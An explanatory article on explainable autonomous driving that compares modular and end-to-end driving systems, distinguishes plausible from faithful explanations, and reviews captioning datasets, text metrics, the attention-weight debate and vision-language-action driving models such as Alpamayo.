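# Explaining robots and self-driving cars with natural language and graph neural networks

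## What an explanation of a driving system has to show

Explainable autonomous driving is research that tries to make the decisions of self-driving cars understandable to people. A self-driving car turns data from its cameras and other sensors into motion many times a second, and in current systems neural networks do much or all of that work. A neural network is a long calculation whose constants, often millions or billions of them, are learned from examples rather than written by engineers, and engineers cannot tell why the car made a decision by reading them. Robots that learn to move from camera images present the same problem.

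Suppose a car driving down a city street at 36 km/h brakes near a traffic cone that stands at the kerb, outside the lane, though nothing blocks the car's way. Engineers call this phantom braking, and they have seen it happen beside a cone in a real test. The screen inside the car displays the sentence, "The car slows down because there is a cone ahead." Whether that sentence explains anything depends on what the passenger wanted to know and how the software arrived at it.

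### Two ways to build a driving system

The older design, the modular pipeline, is a chain of separate programs. Perception finds the objects and lanes around the car and typically outputs labelled boxes with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each road user will be over the next few seconds. Planning chooses the car's trajectory, a list of future positions (waypoints) at fixed time steps. Control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) cites Stanley, which won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge for driverless cars, as an example of this design.

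People can read the results that each stage of this chain passes to the next. An engineer looking into the cone incident might find in the log that perception placed the cone half a metre inside the lane, or labelled it a pedestrian. Either error would explain the braking and trace the fault to perception. *Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) lists among the pipeline's advantages that its clear intermediate results help engineers find the root cause of unexpected behaviour.

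Such a log let investigators of a fatal crash follow the software's error from one stage to the next. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle with an automated driving system killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published the official account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). In passages quoted by Streetsblog USA (2019), the investigators found that the system sensed the woman nearly six seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its label for her kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and with each change it failed to predict her path correctly. According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*,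 the system registered a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the crash, too late to brake safely. The NTSB, however, found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road, with the company's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor.

A pipeline's modules can be hard to interpret even when the data passed between them is readable. Perception is usually a neural network, and a log entry labeled "pedestrian" doesn't show why the network gave that label to a cone. Passing data between modules also loses information. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* notes that pipelines commonly compress moving objects into three-dimensional boxes. The planner never receives what a box leaves out, such as which way a road worker beside the cone is facing.

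The newer design, called end-to-end, replaces the chain with one learned system that runs from sensors to motion. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces it from ALVINN, an early network that mapped road images to steering commands, to PilotNet, which in 2016 steered a car on real roads after training on human driving. An engineer can read the input, such as an image with a cone in it, and the output, a command or trajectory that slows the car. The layers between them contain only numbers, none of which is labeled "cone". *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists this lack of interpretability among the design's significant challenges. A network that outputs a trajectory is easier to inspect than one that outputs raw steering, because a person or a program can check the waypoints against the lane and the obstacles before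 the car follows them. However, the trajectory doesn't show why the network produced it.

Few current systems lack readable intermediate outputs entirely. Guan and colleagues note that many end-to-end systems contain object lists, maps or grids of occupied space, and count as end-to-end because engineers train all the parts together for the final driving task. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such a hybrid. Its components exchange embeddings, which are lists of numbers without a fixed human meaning, and the system also produces readable objects, attributes and road elements. Hybrids can mislead anyone who wants an explanation. When readable and unreadable signals both feed the planner, a correct "cone" entry in the object list does not prove that the entry contributed to the braking.

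Companies disagree on how far to rely on end-to-end networks. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as builders of such networks, and quotes a Waymo executive who says that pure end-to-end systems miss the company's safety bar. Waymo has a head start to defend, and Axios considers the debate open. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that the usual contrast between the two firms is exaggerated. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the company's remedy for what it calls black-box failures, a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Such a layer can block a dangerous plan, but it would probably allow the stop beside the cone, since slowing down for no reason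 need not break any of those rules. In either case, it doesn't explain why the system chose the plan.

### Four questions about one stop

The speed record shows that the car slowed from 36 to about 14 km/h in three seconds. A sentence that reports this is a description of what the car did.

Anyone with the camera image can list what was in the scene, such as a cone at the kerb, a parked van, a shadow across the road, and another car behind.

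An explanation has to show what the planner relied on. The planner is whatever part of the system chooses the next motion, either a module in a pipeline or the later layers of a single network. A cone can be in the picture without affecting the output, which may have depended on the shadow or the van instead. The network may even have used little or no visual evidence. Guan and colleagues warn that jointly trained models can rely too heavily on the car's own speed and route signals and underuse the image. If the car had already begun to slow for some other reason, such a network might just keep slowing.

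An explanation should also show what would have made the car act differently. This requires a counterfactual intervention, which changes one thing and holds the rest fixed. If the car still brakes when the planner is run again without the cone, the cone was not necessary. The planner may still have relied on it, though. If the planner responds to both the cone and a roadworks sign behind it, and either is enough to make the car brake, removing only the cone changes nothing. Interventions can also show where the car's behavior changes, which a list of causes does not. For example, they can show that the car brakes for a cone 30 cm from the lane but ignores one at 60 cm.

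A captioning program could have written the sentence on the screen from the video alone, with no connection to the car's software. The sentence is correct about the braking and the cone, but the word "because" makes a claim about the planner for which the program had no evidence. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) finds a "double promise" in a similar sentence about a pedestrian at a crosswalk: that the stated reason contributed to the manoeuvre, and that the pedestrian was a relevant cause of the slowing.

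The part of an explanation after "because" is the justification. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) classify explanations by their origin. An introspective explanation draws on the internal state of the system that chose the action. A rationalization justifies the action afterwards. It can be true, but the person or machine that produced it may know only what the car did and has no access to the computation behind it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the human explanations their own model learns from are often rationalizations too, since observers wrote them while watching videos of other people's driving. No human can write an introspective explanation of what happened inside the controller.

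### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe this difference for language software in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They call an explanation plausible to the degree that people find it convincing, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can be one without the other. The cone sentence is plausible whatever the planner did, while a printout of every number in the network would be faithful but unconvincing.

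They single out a separate text generator, trained on explanations written by people, as a source of plausible explanations with no guarantee of faithfulness. Training pushes the generator to write as people do, but nothing in it ties the sentences to the model's computation. They worry that a judge could read a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, find the attached reason convincing, and take it for the model's actual reasoning.

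Jacovi and Goldberg reject human ratings as a test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because people who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Ratings measure how plausible an explanation seems. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject usefulness as evidence of faithfulness, and give an invented example in which a program highlights words in a text to explain a model's answers. The program highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights than without them because the sensible-looking ones accompany correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

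Erasure is a better test. Deleting the parts of the input that the explanation calls important should change the output, and deleting the parts it calls unimportant should not. For the car, this means painting the cone out of the camera image. Guan and colleagues list the validity of edited scenes as an open difficulty. A network might, for example, brake for the smudge where the cone used to be.

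Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to pass every such test, because an explanation simplifies and so leaves out some detail. They argue for judging faithfulness by degree, and the degree may differ between models, tasks and inputs. On that view, a method could be dependable for explaining stops at red lights but worthless for stops beside cones, and a single success rate would not show this difference.

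The same caution applies whether a system is explained after the fact or by design. A post-hoc method explains the outputs of a finished system, while a system that is explainable by design includes a readable step in how it reaches its decisions. The second approach may often be safer, but Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs the same tests as any other. Attention maps, which show how much weight a network gives to each part of its input, were once considered inherently interpretable, but later experiments cast doubt on this.

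### Testing the driving is not testing the reason

Studies of driving systems that also produce text usually give two scores, one for the text against reference answers and one for the trajectory against a recording. The standard trajectory score is the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between matching waypoints. For a planned trajectory w and a recorded one v, each with H waypoints,

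ADE = (1/H) · (‖w₁ − v₁‖ + ‖w₂ − v₂‖ + … + ‖w_H − v_H‖).

Suppose a human driver passed the cone at a steady 10 metres per second, while the planner brakes at 2 metres per second squared. With a waypoint every half second for three seconds, the two trajectories lie 0.25, 1, 2.25, 4, 6.25 and 9 metres apart, and the ADE is about 3.8 metres. The distance between the last two waypoints, 9 metres, is the final displacement error (FDE). Neither number measures whether braking was wise. If a child had been standing behind the cone, braking would have been the better decision, but the planner would have received the same poor score. Manalu and colleagues also compute ADE between two trajectories from the same model, before and after they change something, to measure how much the change mattered.

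Scoring a planner against a recording is open-loop testing. The test compares the planner's trajectory with the recorded one, and the next image comes from the recording whatever the planner does. In the cone case, the planner brakes, but the next frame shows the street as seen from a car that never slowed down. Waymo compares this to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic moves but does not respond to the car. In closed-loop testing, usually done in a simulator, the system's actions change what happens next. When the planner brakes for the cone, the car slows down, the vehicle behind has to react, and the cone stays in view for longer, perhaps long enough to bring the car to a stop.

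Open-loop and closed-loop tests can therefore rank the same systems differently. Guan and colleagues attribute this to how the tests are designed. An open-loop test only puts the planner in situations that a competent human driver got into, so it cannot show whether the planner can recover from its own mistakes. It also penalises safe alternatives that differ from the recording, and it can reward a model for extrapolating from the car's speed with little use of the cameras. Closed-loop tests avoid much of this and remain better evidence of good driving, although they rely on a simulator whose images and traffic differ from real ones.

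A system can drive well and produce good sentences even if the sentences play no part in the driving. Manalu and colleagues point out that high scores for both text and trajectory do not establish that the trajectory depends on the stated reason. A planner that relies on a shortcut, paired with a text generator that imitates human captions, would score well on both.

### Who wants to know

How much the gap matters depends on who is asking. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2021) sorts the audience into three classes: passengers, pedestrians, other road users and the auxiliary drivers who supervise a vehicle; developers and mechanics; and auditors, regulators, insurers and accident investigators. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) adds car company executives, and notes that a user with little technical knowledge may be content with a simple reason, while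 an engineer needs enough detail to debug the car.

A passenger who feels the car brake mostly wants to know that there is no emergency, so "slowing down near a cone" may be enough. Kim and colleagues agree that rationalizations can help people accept self-driving cars, but think they are less useful for understanding what causes the behaviour. A safety driver, who sits ready to take over a test vehicle, has a second or two and needs to know whether the system is about to do something wrong. For an engineer, an unfaithful explanation is worse than none. If it cites a cone when a shadow caused the braking, the team will collect thousands of pictures of cones and retrain the network, and the car will brake again at the next similar shadow. An investigator has to establish what the system relied on and whether a different design would have prevented the harm, and other people's liability may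 depend on the answer.

*Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024) reviewed 135 papers and found that only 67 specified who their explanations were for. Without knowing the audience, it is hard to judge whether a plausible explanation is good enough.

### Sentences and graphs

Two families of methods try to explain a driving system's decisions. One produces sentences, either from a separate model that captions the drive or from the driving model itself, which may write out its reasoning before it outputs a trajectory. The other represents the scene as a graph, with road users, objects and lanes as nodes and relations such as "in front of" or "yields to" as edges. A graph neural network then updates each node's numbers by combining them with those of its neighbours. Sentences are easy to read, but it is hard to check whether they reflect how the model made its decision. A graph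 takes more effort to read, but its parts are separate and named, so a researcher can delete the edge between the car and a traffic cone, run the network again and see whether the car still brakes.

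## Captions generated from driving video

In 2018, Kim and colleagues built what they believed was the first system to justify a learned driving controller's decisions with both heat maps and sentences. The controller is a neural network that uses dashcam video to decide how the car moves. A second network uses the same video to generate a sentence such as "the car slows down because the light is red". They linked the two networks through an attention map to give the sentence some connection to the driving.

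### From video frames to motion

Ten times a second, the system shrinks the current video frame to 160 by 90 pixels, stacks it with the previous three frames and passes the stack to the controller. At that size, a traffic light may cover only two or three pixels. A convolutional network slides small learned filters across the stack to detect edges, shapes and parts of objects, and produces a grid of 12 by 20 cells. Each of the 240 cells holds 64 numbers that summarise one region of the scene.

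The controller then gives every cell a weight. A small network scores each cell, using the cell contents and the controller's memory of earlier frames, and a function called softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If xᵢ stands for the 64 numbers in cell i and αᵢ for its weight, the controller computes

y = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + α₂₄₀x₂₄₀.

The context vector y again has 64 numbers. If the cell with the traffic light has a weight of 0.9, y comes almost entirely from that cell's numbers, while a cell with a weight of 0.001 adds almost nothing. An engineer can draw the weights over the image as a heat map.

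The context vector goes into an LSTM, a network that carries information from one moment to the next. Further layers use the LSTM's state and the context vector to predict the car's acceleration and change of course. The controller also receives navigation information and measurements of the car's motion, neither of which passes through the attention map.

Kim and colleagues trained the controller to match human drivers by minimising

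L = Σₜ [(aₜ − âₜ)² + (cₜ − ĉₜ)² + λ·H(αₜ)],

where a and c are the recorded acceleration and change of course at time t, and â and ĉ are the predictions. H is the entropy of the attention map, which is highest when all cells have equal weight and zero when one cell has all of it. A larger λ therefore gives sparser maps, which are easier to read, but it also makes the controller less accurate. The mean error in acceleration was 2.29 metres per second squared with λ at zero, 2.68 with λ at 100 and 5.02 with λ at 1,000. Even the smallest of these errors exceeds the entire deceleration of the car that braked for the cone, at 2 metres per second squared. The test was also open-loop, so it does not show whether the controller could drive a car.

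### Tying the sentence to the controller

Once they had trained the controller, Kim and colleagues froze it and trained the text generator. Nothing that the generator learned could change the driving. The generator is another LSTM, which puts out one word at a time: first the description, then a separator, then the justification. For each word k it computes a second weighted sum, this time over moments in the video:

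zₖ = Σₜ βₖₜ yₜ.

The weights β let different words depend on different frames, so "stops" can depend on a later frame than "red". The generator also receives the controller's predicted acceleration and change of course.

In the version with strongly aligned attention, the vectors yₜ come directly from the controller. The generator has no spatial attention map of its own, so it receives almost no information from image regions that the controller's weights suppress.

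With weakly aligned attention, the generator computes its own map, with weights γᵢ, and training adds a penalty for differing from the controller's map. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another, summed over all frames and multiplied by a constant. For one frame it is

D = Σᵢ αᵢ (log αᵢ − log γᵢ).

Suppose the image had only two cells, and the controller gave 0.8 to the traffic light and 0.2 to the road. If the generator's weights are the same, D is zero. If they are reversed, D is 0.8·log 4 − 0.2·log 4, or about 0.83. Because αᵢ multiplies each term, the penalty comes mostly from cells that have a large weight in the controller's map and a small one in the generator's.

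As a baseline, Kim and colleagues trained a generator without the penalty and called its output rationalization. This generator can weight any part of the scene, but it still receives the predicted acceleration and change of course, and it applies its weights to the convolutional network's output. The experiment therefore measures the effect of aligning the attention, not the effect of access to the controller, which both generators have.

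In one example, the controller's attention map covers the vehicle in front, and the aligned generator produces "because the car in front is moving slowly". The rationalization generator, whose attention map misses that vehicle, produces "because it's turning to the right".

### Whose reasons the dataset contains

Training the generator required thousands of written reasons. The Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation dataset, BDD-X, contains 6,984 dashcam clips of about 40 seconds each, more than 77 hours in total, with over 26,000 annotated actions. Kim and colleagues hired workers who knew US driving rules through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They asked each worker to imagine being a driving instructor, mark when each action began and ended, and type what the driver was doing in one box and why in another. Workers could pause and rewind the video. In one entry, the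 action is a move into the left lane and the reason is a school bus stopping ahead.

These sentences explain a human driver's actions, not the controller's. If the controller predicts hard braking beside a cone where the human driver kept going, the annotation for that moment would still be something like "the car drives down the street because the road is clear". The training data therefore contains no explanations written for the controller's mistakes, which are what an engineer most needs explained.

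### What BLEU, METEOR and CIDEr count

Researchers score captions automatically by comparing each one with a human-written reference sentence. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts how many of the caption's word sequences also occur in the reference. The usual version, BLEU-4, takes the geometric mean of the shares of matching single words, pairs, triples and runs of four, and lowers the result if the caption is too short. METEOR matches individual words, combines the share matched in the caption with the share matched in the reference, and lowers the score when the matches are out of order. CIDEr also compares word sequences, but gives more weight to those that are rare in the dataset, so "school bus" counts for much more than "because the". Papers in this field multiply the scores by 100, and CIDEr can exceed 100.

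Consider a car that stops at a red light, with the reference "because the light ahead has turned red". A generator puts out "because the light ahead has turned green". Six of its seven words match, as do five of six pairs, four of five triples and three of four runs of four. BLEU-4 is the fourth root of

6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 = 3/7,

which is 0.81 out of a possible 1. METEOR, with its original settings, gives about 0.86. Yet the reason is false, and no driver would stop for it. The correct reason "since the signal is red" shares two words with the reference but no pair, so its BLEU-4 is zero, and its METEOR score, counting exact matches only, is about 0.15. CIDEr would give less credit for the common words in the false sentence, but it too would reward "light ahead has turned".

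Real systems make this kind of error. In *Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving*, Kühn, Omeiza and Kunze (2023) show a clip with the reference caption "car is stopping because vehicle is moving on ego's lane", where "ego" means the car itself. Their basic model produced the same sentence, but with "moving" in place of "stopping". They note that BLEU and METEOR compare meaning poorly. *LingoQA* (2023) compared automatic scores with human judgment on answers to questions about driving scenes, given by 15 models and two groups of people. Its own learned scoring model, Lingo-Judge, matched human judgment more closely than BLEU, METEOR, CIDEr or a grader based on GPT-4.

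A caption can also score well by giving the usual reason for an action. Kim and colleagues had two workers annotate each of 998 videos and found 165 stretches where both had written the same description. The CIDEr score between the two workers' justifications was 200.72. When they replaced one justification with one from a different video that had the same description, the score was still 136.72. Someone who knew only what the car did could therefore get about two thirds of the score of someone who had watched the clip. Cars stop mostly for red lights, stop signs and traffic, and a caption generator can learn that from the text alone.

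### What the experiments found

The scores for justifications, and the shares of justifications and descriptions that human judges accepted, were as follows.

| Text generator | BLEU-4 | METEOR | CIDEr | Justifications judged correct | Descriptions judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalization | 6.5 | 12.0 | 62.0 | 64.0% | 92.8% |
| Strongly aligned | 7.1 | 12.2 | 66.1 | 62.4% | 90.8% |
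| Weakly aligned | 7.3 | 12.2 | 69.5 | 66.0% | 93.5% |

Kim and colleagues drew 250 stretches of video at random for the human ratings. Three judges rated each sentence on a four-point scale, and a sentence counted as correct if at least two of them gave it one of the top two grades. About nine in ten descriptions of what the car was doing passed, but only about two in three justifications of why it was doing it.

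Alignment improved the automatic scores a little but did not clearly improve the human ratings. The weakly aligned generator beat rationalization by two percentage points (five clips out of 250), which is less than the standard error of about three points on each rate. The strongly aligned generator, which has the tightest link to the controller, did slightly worse than rationalization. Kim and colleagues suggest that the controller may give weight to regions that are only potentially important, such as a place where a stop sign could have been, and that this confuses the generator.

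If they are right, the sentences that people rated lowest may have been the ones closest to the controller's evidence. The ratings cannot test this, because the judges could only say whether a reason suited the scene. The automatic scores cannot test it either, because they compare the generated sentences with explanations of a human driver's actions. Kim and colleagues call it a good sign that people found sentences more plausible when they were grounded in the controller's state. It may be, but it is evidence only of plausibility, and the case for faithfulness depends on the attention map.

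### The dispute over attention weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested attention maps, which were already a popular way to explain language software. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, such as how much the output changes when a word is removed, and very different weights should produce a different output.

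Neither held consistently. Jain and Wallace used LSTMs that read a text in both directions and then classified it or answered a question about it. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure (how strongly the output responds to small changes in each word) averaged 0.37, where 1 means perfect agreement. On newsgroup posts it was about 0.1. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste", but Jain and Wallace found other weights that highlighted "was" and left the prediction unchanged at 0.01. They argued that if highlighting either word gives the same prediction, the weights do not show which word was responsible.

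Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the network that computes them and searched for new weights separately for each text, so no trained model had produced the new ones. They also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed their own tests. In one, they fixed all attention weights to be equal and retrained the model. This hardly changed accuracy on two news datasets, so attention could not have explained much there. In another, they trained complete models to match the original predictions while using different weights. They succeeded, although these weights differed less from the original ones than those Jain and Wallace had found. They then gave both sets of weights to a simple network that processes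 each word in isolation. For recognising diabetes in hospital records, this network reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.75 with the original weights, 0.50 with the alternative ones and 0.40 with equal ones. The original weights were also clearly better on two of the other three datasets. The trained weights therefore contained real information about which words matter.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that their results should worry anyone who treats attention as the only faithful explanation. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. According to the 2023 survey *Explainability for Large Language Models*, the debate was unlikely to end soon. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) studied whether attention is useful, using only tasks where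 it agrees with other importance measures. From experiments with people, they concluded that it was still ineffective at increasing justified trust and reliance.

This applies to driving with some adjustment. Jain and Wallace found much better agreement, 0.65 on the film reviews, when a simple network processed each word separately before attention combined them. They suspect the problem is recurrent networks, which mix information from the whole text into every position. In the driving controller, a convolutional network computes the cells, and each cell mainly reflects its own part of the image. A heat map over the road is therefore probably less misleading about location than one over the words of a review.

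An attention map can still mislead. Kim and colleagues write that regions outside the attended area cannot affect the output, which is too strong. Softmax never gives a cell zero weight, and the weights depend on the contents of the cells, so changing a low-weight cell can alter the weights of other cells. The controller's memory and the car's speed also affect the output by other routes. Maps may also be too vague to use. When *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) added ordinary visual attention to ChauffeurNet, a driving network, the maps were too diffuse to help anyone interpret the model.

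An earlier system, described by Kim and Canny (2017) in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, tested which regions highlighted in the attention map influenced the steering. This test removed about 60% of the strongly highlighted pixels. Kim and colleagues left the test out of the 2018 system and acknowledged that without it, a highlighted region may have no causal effect on the controller.

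Even a map that passed such a check would show only where the evidence is. Suppose both networks put nearly all their weight on a cell that contains a traffic light and, just below it, the brake lights of a truck. The controller predicts braking, and the generator produces "because the light is red". In the strongly aligned version, both networks receive the same 64 numbers but process them with different learned constants. The controller may depend on the numbers that respond to the brake lights, and the generator on those that respond to the traffic light. Training rewarded the generator for words that annotators use when cars stop near signals, regardless of what the controller had computed. With weak alignment, the two networks have similar maps but do not share the 64 numbers.

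Aligned attention is evidence that both networks gave weight to the same region. To test the generated explanation, a researcher would have to turn the traffic light green in the image, leave the truck unchanged, and see whether the controller still braked. Kim and colleagues report no such experiment.

### From captions to driving models that produce text

The next large dataset, BDD-OIA, replaced free text with fixed labels. In *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020) selected 22,924 five-second clips of crowded streets and had workers label them with four possible actions and 21 possible reasons, such as "traffic light is green" or "solid line on the left". Each explanation is a set of yes-or-no answers, so wrong reasons are easy to count. Xu and colleagues trained one network to predict both actions and reasons. Training on the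 reasons raised the F1 score for actions from 0.675 to 0.734, with the largest gain for left turns and lane changes, which are rare in the dataset.

That result shows that reasons are useful as training data, but not that the network acts on the reasons it reports. The network outputs actions and reasons side by side, and neither depends on the other. It also has a module that selects the ten objects most likely to affect the driving, yet the score for reasons fell only from 0.422 to 0.413 when the researchers had the module select objects at random. The labels also have problems. *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows an image labeled "traffic light is green" with no visible traffic light, and *Improving Explainable Object-induced Model through Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles* (2024) kept only 11,300 images after removing duplicates and images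 with missing annotations.

*ADAPT* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) returned to free text and replaced the older networks with transformers, the architecture behind current language models. One video encoder feeds two parts, one that generates the sentences and one that predicts speed and course, and all three train together. On BDD-X, the CIDEr score for justifications rose from 69.5 to 102.6. This is higher than the 97.5 that Kim and colleagues measured between two human annotators, although on different clips.

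Most of this gain came from better captioning rather than from explaining a controller. When Jin and colleagues removed the part that predicts speed and course, the remaining captioner scored 89.7, about 20 points more than the 2018 system with aligned attention. Predicting the car's motion added another 13 points, probably because it helped the encoder detect what the car was doing. After training, either part of ADAPT can run without the other, so the captioner can describe a car that another system is driving.

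Jin and colleagues also report that human evaluators accepted 90.3% of ADAPT's justifications, and compare this with the 66.0% from 2018. However, their evaluators saw the correct description next to each generated justification, while the 2018 judges saw only the justification.

In commentary driving, drivers say aloud what they observe and intend. To get reasons from the driver, Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues (2022) recorded a driving instructor's commentary for *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary*. They then used a decision tree, a chain of explicit yes-or-no rules, to generate sentences in the same style. Human judges found the sentences about stopping and moving off more intelligible and plausible than those about changing lanes.

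Kühn and colleagues used a related dataset, SAX, with live commentary from drivers in London. Annotators marked how much each road user had influenced the driver, relying partly on what the driver had said. A program then assembled the reference sentences from these labels. The references are therefore closer to the driver's reasons than those in BDD-X, but they are still a human driver's reasons. For justifications, the 2018 design scored 41.1 BLEU on SAX and 0.33 on BDD-X. Much of that difference must come from the text, since SAX uses only 34 different words. The low-scoring sentences on SAX were mostly grammatical but wrong about the scene.

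The paper's headline result, a BLEU score 7.7 times that of the previous best system, should be read with the same care. The higher score, 2.53, is from a version with better control of grammar and sentence length. The lower score, 0.33, is from the researchers' rerun of the 2018 design on the 70% of BDD-X that they could obtain. None of the sentences they inspected from the rerun was completely correct. The 2018 paper had reported a BLEU-4 score of 7.3.

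General models trained on images and text together have since replaced separate captioners. *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* used one such model, OpenAI's GPT-4V, to write richer explanations for BDD-OIA from the last frame of each clip. These are again rationalizations, now written by a machine instead of a person. *Comparative study of adapting pre-trained models for driving behavior video captioning* (2026) was still directly motivated by ADAPT, but it also mentions LINGO-2, which the British company Wayve describes as the first vision-language-action model to drive in closed loop on public roads. Such a model outputs both text and motion. In some versions the text comes first, so the stated reason can influence the driving, which was impossible for a generator attached to a frozen controller.

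## Models that write their reasoning before they act

LINGO-1, which Wayve presented in 2023, explained driving videos and answered questions about them but did not drive. Its training data included commentary that drivers had spoken while driving. Its 2024 successor, LINGO-2, is a vision-language-action model (VLA) in which one language model outputs both the commentary and the trajectory.

Many recent VLAs write a reasoning trace, a passage about the scene and what to do in it, before they output the motion. Whether that text influences the motion depends on how the developers connected the two and what they trained the model on.

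### From images to motion

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words converted into lists of numbers. A VLA converts images into tokens too. Alpamayo, a family of driving VLAs from the chip maker NVIDIA, divides a 448-by-280-pixel camera image into small squares and condenses them into 160 tokens, according to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the first version. Alpamayo also converts the car's recent motion into tokens. The language model then generates text one token at a time, computing each from all the tokens before it, and an action decoder outputs the trajectory.

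Write o for the images and motion history, r for the reasoning trace and τ for the trajectory. The model's probability for a trace and a trajectory together is

p(r, τ | o) = p(r | o) · p(τ | o, r).

Both factors depend on the images, so for the car that braked near a cone, the model may write "slow down because of the cone" while the decoder bases the braking on a shadow in the same images. Supervised training does not rule this out. It raises the probability of the recorded text and trajectory, but if the images and the car's speed are enough to predict the trajectory, training does little to make the network use the text.

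### Four routes from text to motion

Driving VLAs connect text and motion in different ways, which Manalu and colleagues had to sort out before they could test any of them.

AutoVLA writes its reasoning and then continues the same sequence with action tokens, each of which stands for a short movement from a fixed list. The model computes every action token from all the tokens before it, so any word in the reasoning and any part of the image can affect any part of the trajectory.

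After Alpamayo's language model writes its reasoning, a separate decoder produces the trajectory. It receives the language model's internal state, meaning the numbers the model has computed for every image token, motion token and word. The text can affect the whole trajectory, but the decoder also has direct access to the images and could produce a sensible path without the text.

ORION's language model condenses what it has computed into a single planning token, and a generative planner turns that token's numbers into a trajectory. The planner never receives the written text, so a sentence can change the motion only by changing the token. People can't read the token, and reading ORION's text doesn't show them what the planner received.

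OmniDrive's planning head does not depend on the generated text, so replacing an explanation with its opposite would not change the car's path. Manalu and colleagues left OmniDrive out of their experiments for this reason. Training on text may still improve the network that produces both the text and the planned path.

A model's written reasoning can feed into its trajectory without affecting it much. Manalu and colleagues found that editing the reasoning of AutoVLA, ORION and two versions of Alpamayo changed the trajectories much less than blanking out the cameras did.

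### How Alpamayo's decoder works

NVIDIA calls Alpamayo's reasoning trace a chain of causation. It states a driving decision and what in the scene led to it, such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk." The trace is often one sentence, though some examples in the paper have three.

The decoder does not output positions directly, because NVIDIA found that noise in recorded positions disturbed the training. For each of 64 steps, a tenth of a second apart, it outputs an acceleration a and a curvature κ, which is how sharply the path bends. The car's speed v and heading θ follow from these:

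vᵢ₊₁ = vᵢ + 0.1·aᵢ

θᵢ₊₁ = θᵢ + 0.1·κᵢ·vᵢ + 0.005·κᵢ·aᵢ

The positions follow from speed and heading. With an acceleration of −2 metres per second squared for 30 steps and no curvature, a car slows from 10 to 4 metres per second in a straight line, as the car beside the cone did.

To find these accelerations and curvatures, the decoder starts from random numbers and shifts them in a few steps towards a plausible plan, a technique called flow matching. In training, NVIDIA mixes the recorded controls a with random noise ε,

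aₜ = t·a + (1 − t)·ε,

and trains the decoder to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the recorded controls. Suppose the recorded acceleration is −2 and the noise is 1. The direction is then −3, and five steps of 0.2 × (−3) take the number from 1 to −2. A different random start can lead to a different plan, such as passing an obstacle on the other side. At every step, the decoder predicts the direction from the current numbers and the language model's state, so this is where the text can take effect.

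### Where the reasons come from

The model learns to write reasons from recorded drives labelled with the reasons for the driver's actions. NVIDIA built a dataset of 700,000 such video segments for the paper. The paper criticises earlier datasets for giving vague advice ("be cautious"), including background details such as sunny weather, and citing causes that appear in the video only after the driver has acted.

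NVIDIA keeps out such later causes by splitting each clip at a keyframe, usually about half a second before the car changes its behaviour. Human annotators first watch the two seconds before the keyframe and list whatever might matter, such as a pedestrian or a closed lane. They then watch the next six seconds, choose what the car did from a fixed set of 15 decisions, and write a reason that may cite only the causes they listed, the route or traffic rules. People verify about a tenth of the labels. Vision-language models such as GPT-5 write the rest by a similar procedure, using the recorded trajectory as an additional input.

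This keeps later objects out of the explanation, but the annotator still knows what the car did. For the car beside the cone, the list might contain the cone, a parked van and a shadow. When the video then shows the car braking, the cone is the obvious cause to choose, even if the driver was slowing down to read a street sign. NVIDIA also tells annotators to prefer the most immediate cause, so a car waiting third in a queue is labeled as stopping for the car in front, not for the red light. This rule makes the labels consistent, but it means that convention determines which cause is recorded for the driver's action.

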